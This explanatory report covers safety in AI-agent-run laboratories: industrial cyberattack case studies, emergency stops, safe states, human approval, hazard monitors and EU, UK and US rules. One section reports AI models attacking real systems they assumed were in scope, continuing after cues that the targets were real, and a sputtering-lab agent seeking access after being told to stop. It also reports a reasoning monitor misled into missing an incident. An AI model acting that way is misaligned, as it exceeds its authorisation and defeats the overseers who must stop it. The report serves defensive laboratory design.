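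The intruders had entered the companies' office networks months earlier, when employees opened malicious email attachments. They stole staff logins and used them to enter the control networks through the companies' remote connections. On the day of the attack, they used the operators' normal software to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect power lines. The equipment could not distinguish these commands from the operators' own.

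Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. This was possible because the substations still had manual controls and the companies had people who knew how to use them. Restoring remote control took much longer, partly because the intruders had disabled serial-to-network converters at the substations, as another intruder did in Poland ten years later. When ICS-CERT published its alert two months after the attack, all three companies were still running "under constrained operations".

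A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour through a single transmission substation. In 2015, people had opened the breakers remotely, one after another, but this time malicious software could send the commands itself. US-CERT's alert *CrashOverride Malware* (2017) relays descriptions of the software as a new and highly capable platform for attacking industrial control systems. How the intruders first got in is less well documented than for the 2015 attack.

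Staff again restored the power by hand. Joe Slowik, an analyst who re-examined the evidence in 2019, argued that the intruders had also tried to disable protection relays, which could have led to equipment damage when the lines were reconnected. That part of the attack failed, but if Slowik is right, the quick manual recovery was riskier than it looked, because staff did not know about the interference with the relays.

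### The loss of heating in Lviv

In January 2024, part of the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost its heating in freezing weather during a cyberattack. Dragos, a security company that analysed the software used, learned the details of the attack from a cybersecurity centre within Ukraine's security service. The software sent commands in Modbus, a message format that originally had no user names or passwords. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the commands caused malfunctions and false measurements in the heating system.

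SecurityWeek reports that the intruders entered the company's systems in April 2023, about nine months before the attack, probably through an internet-facing router. It says the network had no segmentation, while SANS describes the segmentation as minimal and adds that the intruders were able to obtain users' credentials. Either way, the router seems to have been almost the only boundary between the internet and the heating controllers.

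Accounts of the damage differ. Dragos says that the company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to repair the problem. A spokesperson for the security service told The Record that more than 600 households lost heating and hot water, and that the company quickly restored service. Both accounts come from the same agency, so someone may have confused buildings with households, which is a large difference because a building can hold dozens of households.

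If the firewall in front of the example reactor allowed connections from every computer in the office zone, the reactor would be about as exposed as the heating controllers in Lviv were.

### French refrigerators and other attacks in 2026

The December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites is the most recent with a detailed public account of how the intruder moved between networks. Later attacks have caused a lot of physical damage, but it is less clear which network boundaries the intruders crossed.

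In October 2026, intruders remotely started the defrost function on refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets, and fresh food spoiled. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites a count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores, and says the intruders targeted older versions of the refrigeration controllers' software. France's cybersecurity agency ruled out a sophisticated attack and pointed to basic security failings, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. French authorities have tied the attack to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and requested international arrest warrants, according to *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026).

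No published evidence seems to show that the intruders crossed from one internal network to another, so the attack may have more in common with the attacks on exposed water controllers. It is still relevant to command checks because defrosting is a normal refrigerator function. Checking each unit separately would probably have allowed every command, but limiting how many units could defrost at once might have saved most of the food.

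A British power plant shut down for four days in 2026. Nozomi Networks, which sells industrial security products, presents the shutdown in *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* as a low-effort attack that basic defences could have prevented. How the intruders got in is not publicly known. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes attacks across Western countries that burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires.

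### ALMA and NOIRLab

Two attacks on observatories come closer to the circumstances of a laboratory. In both, staff protected the instruments but lost weeks of research.

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA) is a telescope in Chile made up of 66 radio dishes. On 29 October 2022, users noticed that some of their software had stopped working because criminals were attacking the network with ransomware. The observatory's director told Wild (2022), in *ALMA still recovering from devastating cyberattack*, that the intruders had entered through a virtual private network (VPN), which lets remote users join an internal network, and had most likely used stolen credentials. Thousands of astronomers in several countries use ALMA's data, so the observatory had many accounts to protect.

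ALMA staff quickly isolated the observatory's antennas, data archive and correlator (the computer that combines the antennas' signals), and the intruders reached none of them. But NRAO's *ALMA’s Recovery from October 29 Cyberattack* reports that the attack affected communications and other operational computers, and that ALMA could not observe without them. ALMA (2022) announced that observations had resumed after 48 days.

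ALMA costs about $90 million a year to run whether or not it is observing, or just under $250,000 a day. Its normal running costs over the 48-day shutdown were about $12 million. That figure excludes the work of rebuilding the network and the lost science. Astronomers whose observations were scheduled during the shutdown lost their slots, and one small programme got only half its data. Wild quotes an astronomer who was concerned about early-career researchers, who may need the data to apply for their next job.

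The second attack affected NOIRLab, the US national centre for ground-based optical astronomy, which detected it on the morning of 1 August 2023 (NOIRLab, 2023). Staff stopped observations at the Gemini North telescope in Hawaii, left the telescope safely pointing straight up, and shut down the Gemini computer systems. Gemini South, the twin telescope in Chile, was already closed for engineering work. NOIRLab credits the staff's quick reactions with preventing damage to the observatory, but has not published how the intruders got in or how close they came to reaching the telescopes.

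Eight days later, NOIRLab disconnected the network of several other telescopes in Chile as a precaution. Astronomers could no longer operate two large telescopes remotely, so staff on the mountain made the observations for them. Some smaller telescopes belonged to other organisations, which also ran them remotely. When these telescopes lost their connection, NOIRLab's staff had to help put them into a safe state.

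Both Gemini telescopes were observing again by 29 September, almost two months after the attack, but NOIRLab was still running the two large telescopes in Chile in restricted modes. A week later, NOIRLab's *Cyber Incident Update for Astronomy Community* (2023) said that Gemini was still not accepting some kinds of observing proposals. NOIRLab does not appear to have published what the shutdown cost.

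These cases show why a laboratory should not expect zones to keep its experiments running. If an attack disabled the scheduler in the example laboratory, the laboratory could lose a month of work even if the hydrogen valve and the reactor stayed safe. The telescopes in Chile had people nearby, but a laboratory that disconnects its network at 2 a.m. may have nobody there to check what its equipment is doing.

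### Oldsmar, which may not have been an attack

In February 2021, an operator at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Water plants use small amounts of this caustic chemical to control acidity. The operator changed the setting back at once, and the water supply was never affected. The local sheriff announced that somebody had broken into the system remotely, and the case became a standard example of a cyberattack on drinking water.

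Officials were later much less certain that an intruder caused the Oldsmar incident. In 2023, the FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. The former city manager said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The incident therefore should not count as a case of failed network separation.

According to an early government advisory, the plant's computers shared one password for remote access. With a shared password, a log can show that somebody changed a setting but not who did it. If an agent and three researchers all use one account on the example reactor, the laboratory might not be able to tell after a fire which of them changed a setting.

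### What the failures have in common

The table leaves out Oldsmar, and the French case because nothing shows that the intruders crossed a boundary.

| Case | How the intruders got in | Boundary they crossed | Physical effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, 2009–2010 | Carried media, such as USB drives | An air gap | Centrifuges broke | Stuxnet acted only on one arrangement of equipment |
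| German steel mill, reported in 2014 | Emails aimed at employees | Office network to production network | Massive damage, including to a blast furnace | Not public |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Email attachments, then real staff logins | Office networks to control networks | About 225,000 customers lost power | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Not well documented | Into the controls of a transmission substation | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Staff restored power by hand |
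| ALMA, 2022 | VPN, probably with stolen credentials | Into the observatory's network, but not its antennas | None, but observations stopped for 48 days | Staff isolated the antennas, correlator and archive |
| NOIRLab, 2023 | Not published | Not published | None reported, but the Gemini telescopes lost almost two months | Staff secured the telescopes and disconnected networks |
| Lviv, 2024 | Probably an internet-facing router | Almost none beyond the router | Homes lost heating in freezing weather | Repairs, within about two days |

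**Remote access.** In Ukraine in 2015 and probably at ALMA, the intruders came in through connections that the owners had set up for their own staff. Because these connections were working as designed, adding more firewalls might not have helped. Requiring more than a password, as NCSC recommends, makes stolen logins harder to use.

**Stolen and shared accounts.** The intruders in Lviv also obtained real users' credentials. A boundary that checks only the account lets in anyone who has the password. Shared accounts make this worse because more people know the password and an extra user is harder to notice.

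A computer can join two networks by connecting to them at different times, as portable equipment seems to have done at Natanz. Some machine or connection must also have joined the two networks at the steel mill, but the published accounts do not identify it. In a laboratory, a laptop that a service engineer carries from site to site could join networks in the same way as the equipment at Natanz.

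No cable crossed the air gap at Natanz, but malware still got in. The research facilities in the Trusted CI study had no standard way to check whether their networks were isolated. The example laboratory could check its plan by trying to connect to the hydrogen PLC from the agent's computer. It would need to repeat the test after any change to the network, since one new cable can invalidate the earlier result.

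These cases can't show how often separation fails, because nobody writes an incident report when a firewall blocks a connection. Separation also partly worked at ALMA and NOIRLab, because staff could disconnect systems along existing network boundaries.

In several of these cases, people limited the harm by driving to a substation or securing a telescope by hand. An automated laboratory saves money by running without staff at night, so it can't rely on the kind of manual intervention that ended the Ukrainian blackouts.

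### When the intruder is the laboratory's own agent

An outside intruder has a lot to do before causing physical harm, which gives the owners a chance to notice a strange login or an unfamiliar program. The intruders in Lviv had access for about nine months before causing harm, and those in Ukraine spent months in office networks collecting login credentials.

The laboratory gives its agent most of what those intruders had to work for, including an account, a description of each device, and tools that produce correct commands. The agent could send a harmful command in its first minute, and its login would look normal because it is authorized to log in. Neither training staff to spot malicious emails nor requiring two-factor authentication at the VPN would prevent this.

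The effect on the zones in the example laboratory depends on the device:

- **The hydrogen valve.** The agent has no permitted route to it, and neither does an outsider who has taken over an office laptop. Both meet the same firewall and the same one-way gateway, so the zones protect the valve equally well against either.
- **The reactor.** An outsider would have to get into the office zone, learn about the order service and produce an order in the right format. The agent does this every night. The zones barely slow it down, because the laboratory built a route for it, and the command check and the heater's cut-out have to provide the protection.
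- **An instrument whose PC runs the agent.** The agent starts on the far side of the last firewall. An outsider who broke into the same PC would have completed the whole journey that the intruders in Ukraine made.

A laboratory could therefore use industrial cases to decide where to put its network boundaries, but it should assume that the agent has already crossed every boundary its orders can pass through.

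Evidence from outside laboratories suggests that untested isolation is also a problem with AI agents. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests because environments believed to be isolated had internet access. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute's latest published result on that network.

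The simulated network was small and had no defenders, and the evaluators had instructed the model to attack it, which a laboratory's agent would not be told to do. But the model began with access to the network, as a laboratory's agent does, and the result dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better. A laboratory would be unwise to rely on an agent being unable to find its way through a poorly separated network.

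### Where the comparison with human attackers fails

The people who attacked the Ukrainian grid and the heating in Lviv wanted to cause harm, and both attacks came in winter, when losing power or heat is most dangerous. An agent's mistakes are not intended to cause harm, so most of them will affect harmless settings at harmless times. A defence that a determined attacker might defeat, such as the trapped-ion filter, may still be good enough against an agent's mistakes.

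Agents make up for this by sending many commands. As an invented example, if a laboratory's agents send 10,000 commands a week and try a route they should not use once in every 100,000 commands, the laboratory would see about five such attempts a year. A small chemistry laboratory might go decades without attracting a skilled human attacker, but its agents work every night and may soon use a firewall gap that no outsider would have found.

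Agents may also assume that they are allowed to act on a system because they can reach it. In one of the incidents Anthropic studied, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's system from the exercise network and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

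An agent might obey a note saying that the hydrogen PLC is off limits, even though a human criminal would ignore it, so the laboratory should write the limits down but not depend on them. In similar replays, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The agent in the sputtering laboratory also continued when its instructions required it to stop.

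Another difference is that human intruders usually hide their actions. Stuxnet, for example, showed operators false readings. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions in the four incidents it assessed, although the assessment did not cover a separate incident during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. If laboratory agents also don't hide their actions, operators should be able to detect a problem from ordinary logs much sooner than with a human intruder.

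The agent's own explanation is less dependable than the log. Anthropic tested monitoring software that read the models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Someone reviewing a night's laboratory work should check which devices the agent contacted and what it sent them before reading its explanation.

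The same model may also be working in many laboratories at once. A human attacker usually has to find a way into each site, although identical controllers can make this quick, as in the French supermarkets. If a vendor replaces a model with a version that is more likely to try unapproved routes, every laboratory that uses it could have the problem within the same week. There is no published case of this in laboratories.

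The comparison between an agent and a human attacker is closest when an outsider takes control of the agent, for example through a prompt injection. The agent then serves the outsider's aims, and the outsider gets the agent's access without needing a stolen password. Network zones confine the attack to what the agent can reach, which is a good reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow even if it has never made a serious mistake.

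Unlike Stuxnet, which could spread on USB sticks, an agent has no way to cross an air gap by itself, but a person can carry its code across. Suppose an agent writes a script for an instrument that it has no permission to use, and a researcher copies the script to the instrument PC to save time. The script then runs without passing through a firewall or the command check. Anyone who carries an agent's script to an isolated instrument should put it through the same checks as a script that arrives over the network.

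## How is equipment stopped when an agent has gone wrong?

Suppose the agent has set the example reactor dangerously hot, and a researcher notices and closes the agent's program. The reactor stays hot because its controller maintains the setting without the agent. The agent's next order may also be waiting in the scheduler's queue. Stopping the agent, cancelling the job and bringing the machine to a safe state are separate steps, and only the last removes the danger.

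### Stopping the agent does not stop the machine

In the sputtering laboratory, the agent's process ended partway through a run because its login credentials had expired. Penkov and colleagues report that the machine continued the recipe, which was useful because the recipe was sound. If the recipe had been dangerous, ending the agent's process would have left the machine running and removed a program that could have aborted the run.

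Stopping the agent is enough if no machine has started. In that study, a supervising AI session stopped two of the agent's sessions before either had uploaded a recipe, so the equipment needed no attention.

The effect of cancelling a job depends on the software. The sputtering software's abort command ends the recipe and starts a full shutdown, but a simpler scheduler might delete the remaining steps and leave the heater at its last setting. Pausing can be worse. When a recipe hit a fault, the sputtering system paused without closing any valves or stopping any gas, because nobody had defined what the machine should do while it waited. The agent chose to retry in five consecutive runs, and each retry worked. On the example reactor, a pause like that could leave hydrogen flowing.

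In an emergency, staff should first make the equipment safe. They should then cut off the agent's access and clear the queue before anyone resets a device, because the agent may try to restart the stopped run.

### Stop categories and robot arms

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine:

| Category | What the stop does | Effect on the robot arm |
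|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the motors' power immediately | The arm may stop abruptly and spill an open vial |
| 1 | Slows the motors under control, then cuts their power | The arm comes to rest more smoothly and ends without power |
| 2 | Slows the motors under control and leaves their power on | The arm holds its position, ready to continue |

A category 2 stop makes it easy to resume work after somebody has reached in to collect a plate. But the motors still have power, so the person's safety depends on electronics that keep the arm still.

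A stop is safety-rated if engineers have worked out how often it fails dangerously and designed it to meet a recognised standard. Universal Robots (2018) publishes such figures for three of its arms. Pressing the emergency-stop button starts two functions at once. The first slows the joints and then cuts the power, which takes at most about 300 milliseconds on the smallest arm and 400 on the other two. The second cuts the power after 524 milliseconds, whatever the first has done. If all the joint monitoring failed at full speed, the arm could take 1,250 milliseconds to stop.

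Even when a stop works properly, equipment can injure someone before it comes to rest. An arm that moves at 1 metre a second and slows evenly over 400 milliseconds travels another 20 cm. A light curtain or door has to keep people at least that far away, plus the distance they can move while the arm is stopping.

Doors and light curtains normally trigger a separate function, the protective stop, which is a category 2 stop on these arms. Universal Robots gives it a dangerous failure rate of 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For an arm that runs all year, that is:

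3.15 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.0028 failures a year

This is about one failure every 360 years. The figure covers only the robot's part of the stop, so the laboratory has to add the failure rate of its door switch. In the example laboratory, opening the guard door is supposed to cut the motors' power, so the installer would have to connect the switch as an external emergency stop instead.

A stop command from an agent has no safety rating. It may have to pass through the agent's program, the network, the scheduler and the instrument PC, and a fault in any of them can block it. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* tells users to treat even the emergency-stop button as a complementary measure, not as a safeguard. Unlike a guard door, the button works only if someone notices the danger and presses it.

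Agents may soon command both companies' arms through the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). Anthropic reports that Doosan is testing the standard and that Universal Robots plans to support it. QuEra used MHS to let Claude work on its lasers, and its *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the standard enforces emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. That is useful, but an MHS driver is still software, so a stop that is independent of the model can still depend on the control system. Carnegie Mellon's trial showed that the system would not start a movement while an emergency stop was active. Stopping an arm that is already moving is a different task, and the laboratory should leave it to the arm's own safety functions.

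### When cutting the power is dangerous

Cutting the power usually leaves a robot arm close to a safe state, but it may not make a chemical reaction safe. Suppose the example reactor is at 60 °C and already contains all the ingredients of a heat-producing reaction. The reaction gives off 100 watts, and a pump circulates cold water around the vessel to carry the heat away. Somebody sees smoke from another instrument and presses a button that cuts the power to the whole bench. This turns off the heater, but it also stops the cooling pump and the stirrer.

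A litre of solvent might need about 2,000 joules to warm by 1 °C, so without cooling the temperature rises by:

100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05 °C a second, or 3 °C a minute

If the solvent boils at 78 °C, the remaining 18 °C would take six minutes at that rate. But most reactions speed up as they get hotter. If this one doubles its heat output with every 10 °C, the solvent boils after about three and a half minutes. These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory would need to measure its own reaction, but a stop can turn a controlled reaction into an emergency before somebody can come in from home.

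The laboratory therefore has to choose a safe state for each device:

| Device | Safe state during this reaction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | Off | It adds heat |
| Hydrogen valve | Closed | Escaping gas could ignite |
| Cooling pump | Running | The reaction is still producing heat |
| Stirrer | Running | Still liquid in the middle of the vessel cools poorly |
| Robot arm | Still, with the gripper closed | An open gripper would drop its vial |
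| Ventilation | Running | It removes vapour and leaked gas |

The pump and stirrer then need a power supply that the bench's emergency button doesn't cut, preferably with a battery in case the building loses power. But a stirrer that keeps turning can catch a sleeve, so it needs a guard and its own switch nearby.

Changing the experiment may be simpler. If a pump adds one ingredient slowly, and the ingredient reacts as soon as it arrives, the reaction stops producing heat soon after the pump stops. Losing power is then much less dangerous, because the vessel never holds much unreacted material. This fails if the reaction is slower than expected and the ingredient builds up. The safe state depends on the chemistry as well as the equipment, so if an agent changes the recipe, the previous safe state may no longer be safe.

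### Four hazards in the software

A laboratory may still want to use software to stop a run, because this can save the sample and the equipment. Penkov and colleagues found four hazards in their sputtering system and expect the same ones in any software interface that an agent uses to operate hardware.

**An accepted command may not be carried out.** The control software replies as soon as it accepts a command. If an interlock then blocks the action, only the event log shows it, so the agent has to send a second request to find out what the machine did, and the reading it gets back can also be wrong. In the first run, the power supplies were delivering no voltage, but the agent's reading of them had not updated, so it could not tell that the plasma had failed to start. A person at the machine saw the problem and ordered the abort.

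If the network drops just after an agent sends a command, the agent can't tell whether the machine acted on it. The software that relays the agent's requests resends only requests for information, since repeating a command could switch a valve twice. The agent has to check the machine's state before it tries again. A laboratory could make an exception for simple stop commands, because sending "turn the heater off" twice does no harm, whereas sending "raise the temperature by 10 °C" twice adds 20 °C.

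**Commands can fail silently or take effect slowly.** The control software discarded one wrongly formatted command and logged nothing, so the sender believed that a power supply was on when it was off. The same fault in a command to switch something off would be more dangerous. The command to abort a recipe returned long before the machine was safe, because the shutdown took around 30 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a closed vacuum chamber, but a robot arm can injure somebody in less than a second.

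A dialog box can stall the shutdown until someone dismisses it, which at night might mean the next morning. Recipes can open a box that waits for the operator's answer, and the box stays open after an abort. The agent's record would still show that the abort command had gone through normally.

**The machine's reported state can be out of date.** The list of active alarms keeps every alarm until an operator clears it, so a listed alarm may refer to a problem that has already ended. The agent can also lose access to the interface without knowing whether somebody disabled the server or a key or licence is missing, because the server is unreachable in each case. If staff cut off an agent this way, it might treat the lost connection as a fault and try to repair it. A clear message that a person has stopped the run could help, but it might not be enough, since the sputtering agent kept checking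 for access after being instructed to stop.

Penkov and colleagues recorded 16 defects during the chamber runs and attributed none of them to the agent. Penkov's company sells the control software, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults. A better model would not have removed the dialog box or shortened the shutdown. Staff can look for similar problems by deliberately aborting harmless runs at different points and timing how long each device takes to become safe.

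### People who approve and people who sleep

Several of the laboratories described so far have a person approve an agent's riskier actions. This can work well for a few important decisions, but it works badly if actions need approval all night and nobody is there to give it.

noze reports that Claude's pauses for approval left some experiments at QuEra idle until morning. QuEra doesn't mention the pauses in its own account, which describes an agent that experimented continuously, including overnight, while engineers set the scope and reviewed every step. Both accounts can be true if the engineers did much of their reviewing afterwards. They could hardly have approved everything in advance, because the agent tried roughly 12,500 settings while tuning a laser. At ten seconds each, the approvals would have taken almost 35 hours.

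QuEra used automatic recovery for most of this work. If a new setting made the laser lose its frequency, software detected the loss and restored the previous setting. According to QuEra (2026), the finished recovery program runs without a model, so the engineers could focus on one program instead of thousands of separate actions.

A chemical reaction can't be reversed the way a laser setting can, so the example laboratory could require approval only for steps that are dangerous or hard to reverse. It would also have to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. QuEra's idle laser could safely be left until morning, but a reactor held at 80 °C would still be running a reaction. If no answer came within ten minutes, the scheduler could start a cool-down that the chemists had already tested.

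Too many requests make approval less reliable as well as slower. If an agent sends 200 requests a night and one a month is dangerous, the person reviewing them sees about 6,000 requests for every one that should be refused, and will probably start approving them out of habit. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler pressed the key to proceed for much the same reason.

Alarms can overload people in a similar way. If the cooling pump fails, the laboratory might get separate alarms for low flow, high temperature, high pressure and a late experiment. Somebody who has just woken up has to work out that one pump caused them all. An alarm should therefore go off only when a person has to act, and its message should include what to do. Ordinary events can go in a log.

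The overheating reactor in the earlier example leaves three and a half minutes to respond, so no approval or alarm can be its main protection at night. Logging in remotely is faster than driving to the laboratory, but it depends on the network and can't close a manual valve.

People are most useful when they can see something the agent can't. The person at the sputtering machine noticed the missing plasma while the agent had only an old reading. At QuEra, a laser specialist stopped the agent more than once from pursuing results that looked right but weren't. Both knew the equipment well. A student who approves a command on a phone, seeing only the agent's description, is much less likely to catch a mistake.

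### Chemist Eye and other monitors

A monitor that doesn't depend on the agent can check the laboratory for hazards when people can't. Chemist Eye, the system tested on recordings from the Liverpool laboratory, uses ordinary, depth and infrared cameras. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues designed it to sound a warning, message the staff and try to move mobile robots away from fires, exits and people without protective clothing. A simple switch could not do most of this, since door contacts and thermostats can't detect a person lying on the floor.

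If the system's 88% score for spotting hazards is a detection rate, it missed 12 hazards in every 100. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows at most 10 failures in 100. The 88% covers several kinds of hazard, so the rate for fires alone could be higher or lower. The system scored 95% for choosing a response, so if errors at the two stages are unrelated, it would get both right about 84% of the time (0.88 × 0.95).

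Suppose a hardwired cut-out fails in 1 overheating event in 100, while a monitor misses 12 in 100. If the failures are unrelated, and somebody acts on every warning, the two together miss:

0.01 × 0.12 = 0.0012, or about 1 event in 800

Without the cut-out, the monitor misses about 1 in 8. This is only an illustration, because Chemist Eye's score doesn't measure how well it would detect an overheating reactor.

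A higher score would not make the monitor equivalent to a hardwired stop. The monitor needs a clear view, a working computer and usually a network, and it can lose all of them in a fire. A large model may also need seconds to interpret an image, while the robot arm can stop in 400 milliseconds. If the monitor and the agent use the same model, both may fail to detect the same glass vessel. The monitor also depends on other machines to carry out its response, and a robot whose software has frozen won't drive away from a fire.

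Moving a robot can itself be hazardous, for instance if a false alarm sends it towards somebody behind a bench, so its own collision protection has to stay active during the move.

Besides having the monitor send messages, the laboratory could wire it to a relay that triggers the same stop as the emergency button. The monitor would have no way to release that stop or switch off the cut-out. After a false alarm, the laboratory would lose the run, and a person would have to check the room and reset the equipment by hand. If the monitor failed to detect a fire, the guard door, the cut-out and the gas shut-off would all still work.

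## What do laws and standards require of an automated laboratory?

Engineering advice binds a laboratory only when a law or a contract makes it compulsory. Most of the binding rules cover machines, chemicals and networked products, and they apply whether a person or an agent sends the commands. They put duties on the manufacturer of each device, on the integrator (whoever combines devices into one working system) and on the laboratory as an employer. A European research group that builds its own robot cell can hold all three roles.

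### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January in the original text. It replaces a 2006 directive and binds manufacturers directly. It will also apply in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The regulation covers powered equipment with at least one moving part, such as a robot arm or a centrifuge, but not a laser or power supply without moving parts.

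Manufacturers must design a machine so that connecting another device to it, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. They must protect the software and data that safety depends on against "accidental or intentional corruption", and the machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Because this covers accidental corruption, if an agent raises a robot arm's speed limit while trying to finish a job, the manufacturer probably can't excuse the unprotected limit by arguing that nobody attacked the machine.

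The control system must also withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to make it dangerous. A lost network connection must not create a hazard, and a stop command must take priority over a start command. Normally a machine may start only when somebody deliberately operates a control, but in automatic mode it may start without intervention if this is safe. An agent could therefore start a robot arm inside a closed cell at night.

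These rules protect people, not experiments. According to IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, the related standard, EN 50742, covers a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions, but not general IT security. An intruder could therefore still copy data from a robotic arm that meets the standard.

Stricter rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If a safety component has self-evolving behaviour and relies on machine learning, the manufacturer must have an outside body assess it.

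An agent that chooses 80 °C to improve a yield would not trigger that assessment, because it isn't performing a safety function, but a camera system that stops robots when somebody collapses might. It is unclear whether a model that no longer learns after its sale counts as self-evolving. The European Commission is preparing a guide that could help, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. An expert group had endorsed the chapter on corruption and control systems on 5 November.

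The EU has also changed which law covers AI in machinery. Until July 2026, manufacturers had to follow overlapping rules in the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. An amendment in force since 27 July moved the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028 under the amended text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The general safety rules may therefore apply for up to a year and a half without the detailed ones for AI.

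Some manufacturers also wanted more time for the cybersecurity rules. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay until December 2027, because the requirements were unclear and the supporting standards were late. Trade unions had opposed an earlier version of this request in November 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they argued that the dangers of remote access were not new and that companies that had not prepared would not do so if given more time. The EU does not appear to have granted the delay.

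### Does the research exclusion cover a self-driving laboratory?

The regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exclusion covers much less than everything in a university's laboratories.

The European Commission explained nearly identical wording in its guide to the 2006 directive. The exclusion covers equipment that a laboratory builds for particular research projects and stops using when they end. It does not cover machinery that stays in the laboratory for general research, or machinery used for other purposes such as testing. In DGUV's *Manufacturing and operation of equipment designed for research purposes* (2012), Germany's statutory accident insurers suggest that "temporary" generally means no more than three years. Neither document binds a court, and both interpret the older law, but its wording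 has hardly changed.

| Equipment | Does the exclusion apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial robot arm | No | The manufacturer did not design it specially for a research project |
| A permanent cell containing that arm | Probably not | The laboratory uses it for one project after another |
| A home-built rig for a two-year project, then dismantled | Probably yes | It is both specially built and temporary |
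| The same rig, kept for later projects | Probably not | It has become general research equipment |

The Commission's older guide says that industrial robots are usually "partly completed machinery", because a robot arm without a tool and a task can't do a specific job. The arm's manufacturer supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of which requirements the arm meets. Whoever adds the gripper, the guard and the control program makes the finished machine.

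If the laboratory does this for its own use, the Machinery Regulation treats it as the manufacturer. The laboratory must then assess the risks, prepare technical documents, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. A group that buys an arm and connects it to a plate reader may not realise it has taken on these duties.

Most self-driving laboratories probably fall outside the exclusion, because people build them as general platforms that can run many experiments. DGUV says that equipment still under development needs no declaration of conformity, but a laboratory that called its platform unfinished after ten years would find that hard to reconcile with the three-year limit.

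An excluded rig must still be safe. DGUV tells builders to assess its risks and write operating instructions even when it needs no CE mark, and the operator must separately assess how people will use it. Purchased pumps and drives need their own CE marks. DGUV also says that the German rules on pressure equipment apply unconditionally to research equipment, so the example reactor would have to meet them even if it were called a temporary research rig.

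### Default passwords and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that people can reasonably be expected to connect to a device or network, even indirectly. According to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), this includes components sold separately. The CRA therefore applies to most networked laboratory instruments, including the serial-to-network converter in front of the example reactor. It excludes some products with their own EU rules, such as medical devices, and any rig that a laboratory builds for itself and never supplies to anyone else.

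The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products must come with secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. A printed password shared by thousands of devices would be hard to justify under those rules. But a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different default settings for a tailor-made product, which could include a custom instrument.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that somebody is exploiting a security flaw in their product have had to give an early warning within 24 hours and send a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The laboratory that uses the product doesn't have these duties.

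The CRA's main requirements do not apply to a product sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it later. For products that are covered, manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, but many instruments last much longer.

The United Kingdom has had a more explicit ban on shared default passwords since 29 April 2024, under its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Each product must have its own password or let the user choose one. But the Act covers consumer products, including the same products when they are sold to businesses. It could apply to an ordinary webcam pointed at the bench, but not to a specialised chemical analyser.

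California's law, in force since 2020, is not limited to consumer devices. A device that allows logins from outside the local network must have either a unique password or a step that makes the user set a new one before first use. This could apply to a laboratory instrument, but not to one that accepts logins only from the local network.

### American workplace and accelerator rules

The United States has no general counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. Most of the relevant federal rules come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and bind employers. Federal OSHA does not cover employees of state universities, although states that run their own approved programmes must protect them. These rules also generally do not cover students who are not employees.

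OSHA's laboratory standard covers exposure to hazardous chemicals and requires a written chemical hygiene plan, which must specify when an experiment needs approval before it begins. The standard does not mention AI, but a laboratory could use this requirement to decide which of an agent's experiments need a chemist's approval. The standard barely covers robot arms, which fall under general rules on machine guarding and on isolating power during maintenance.

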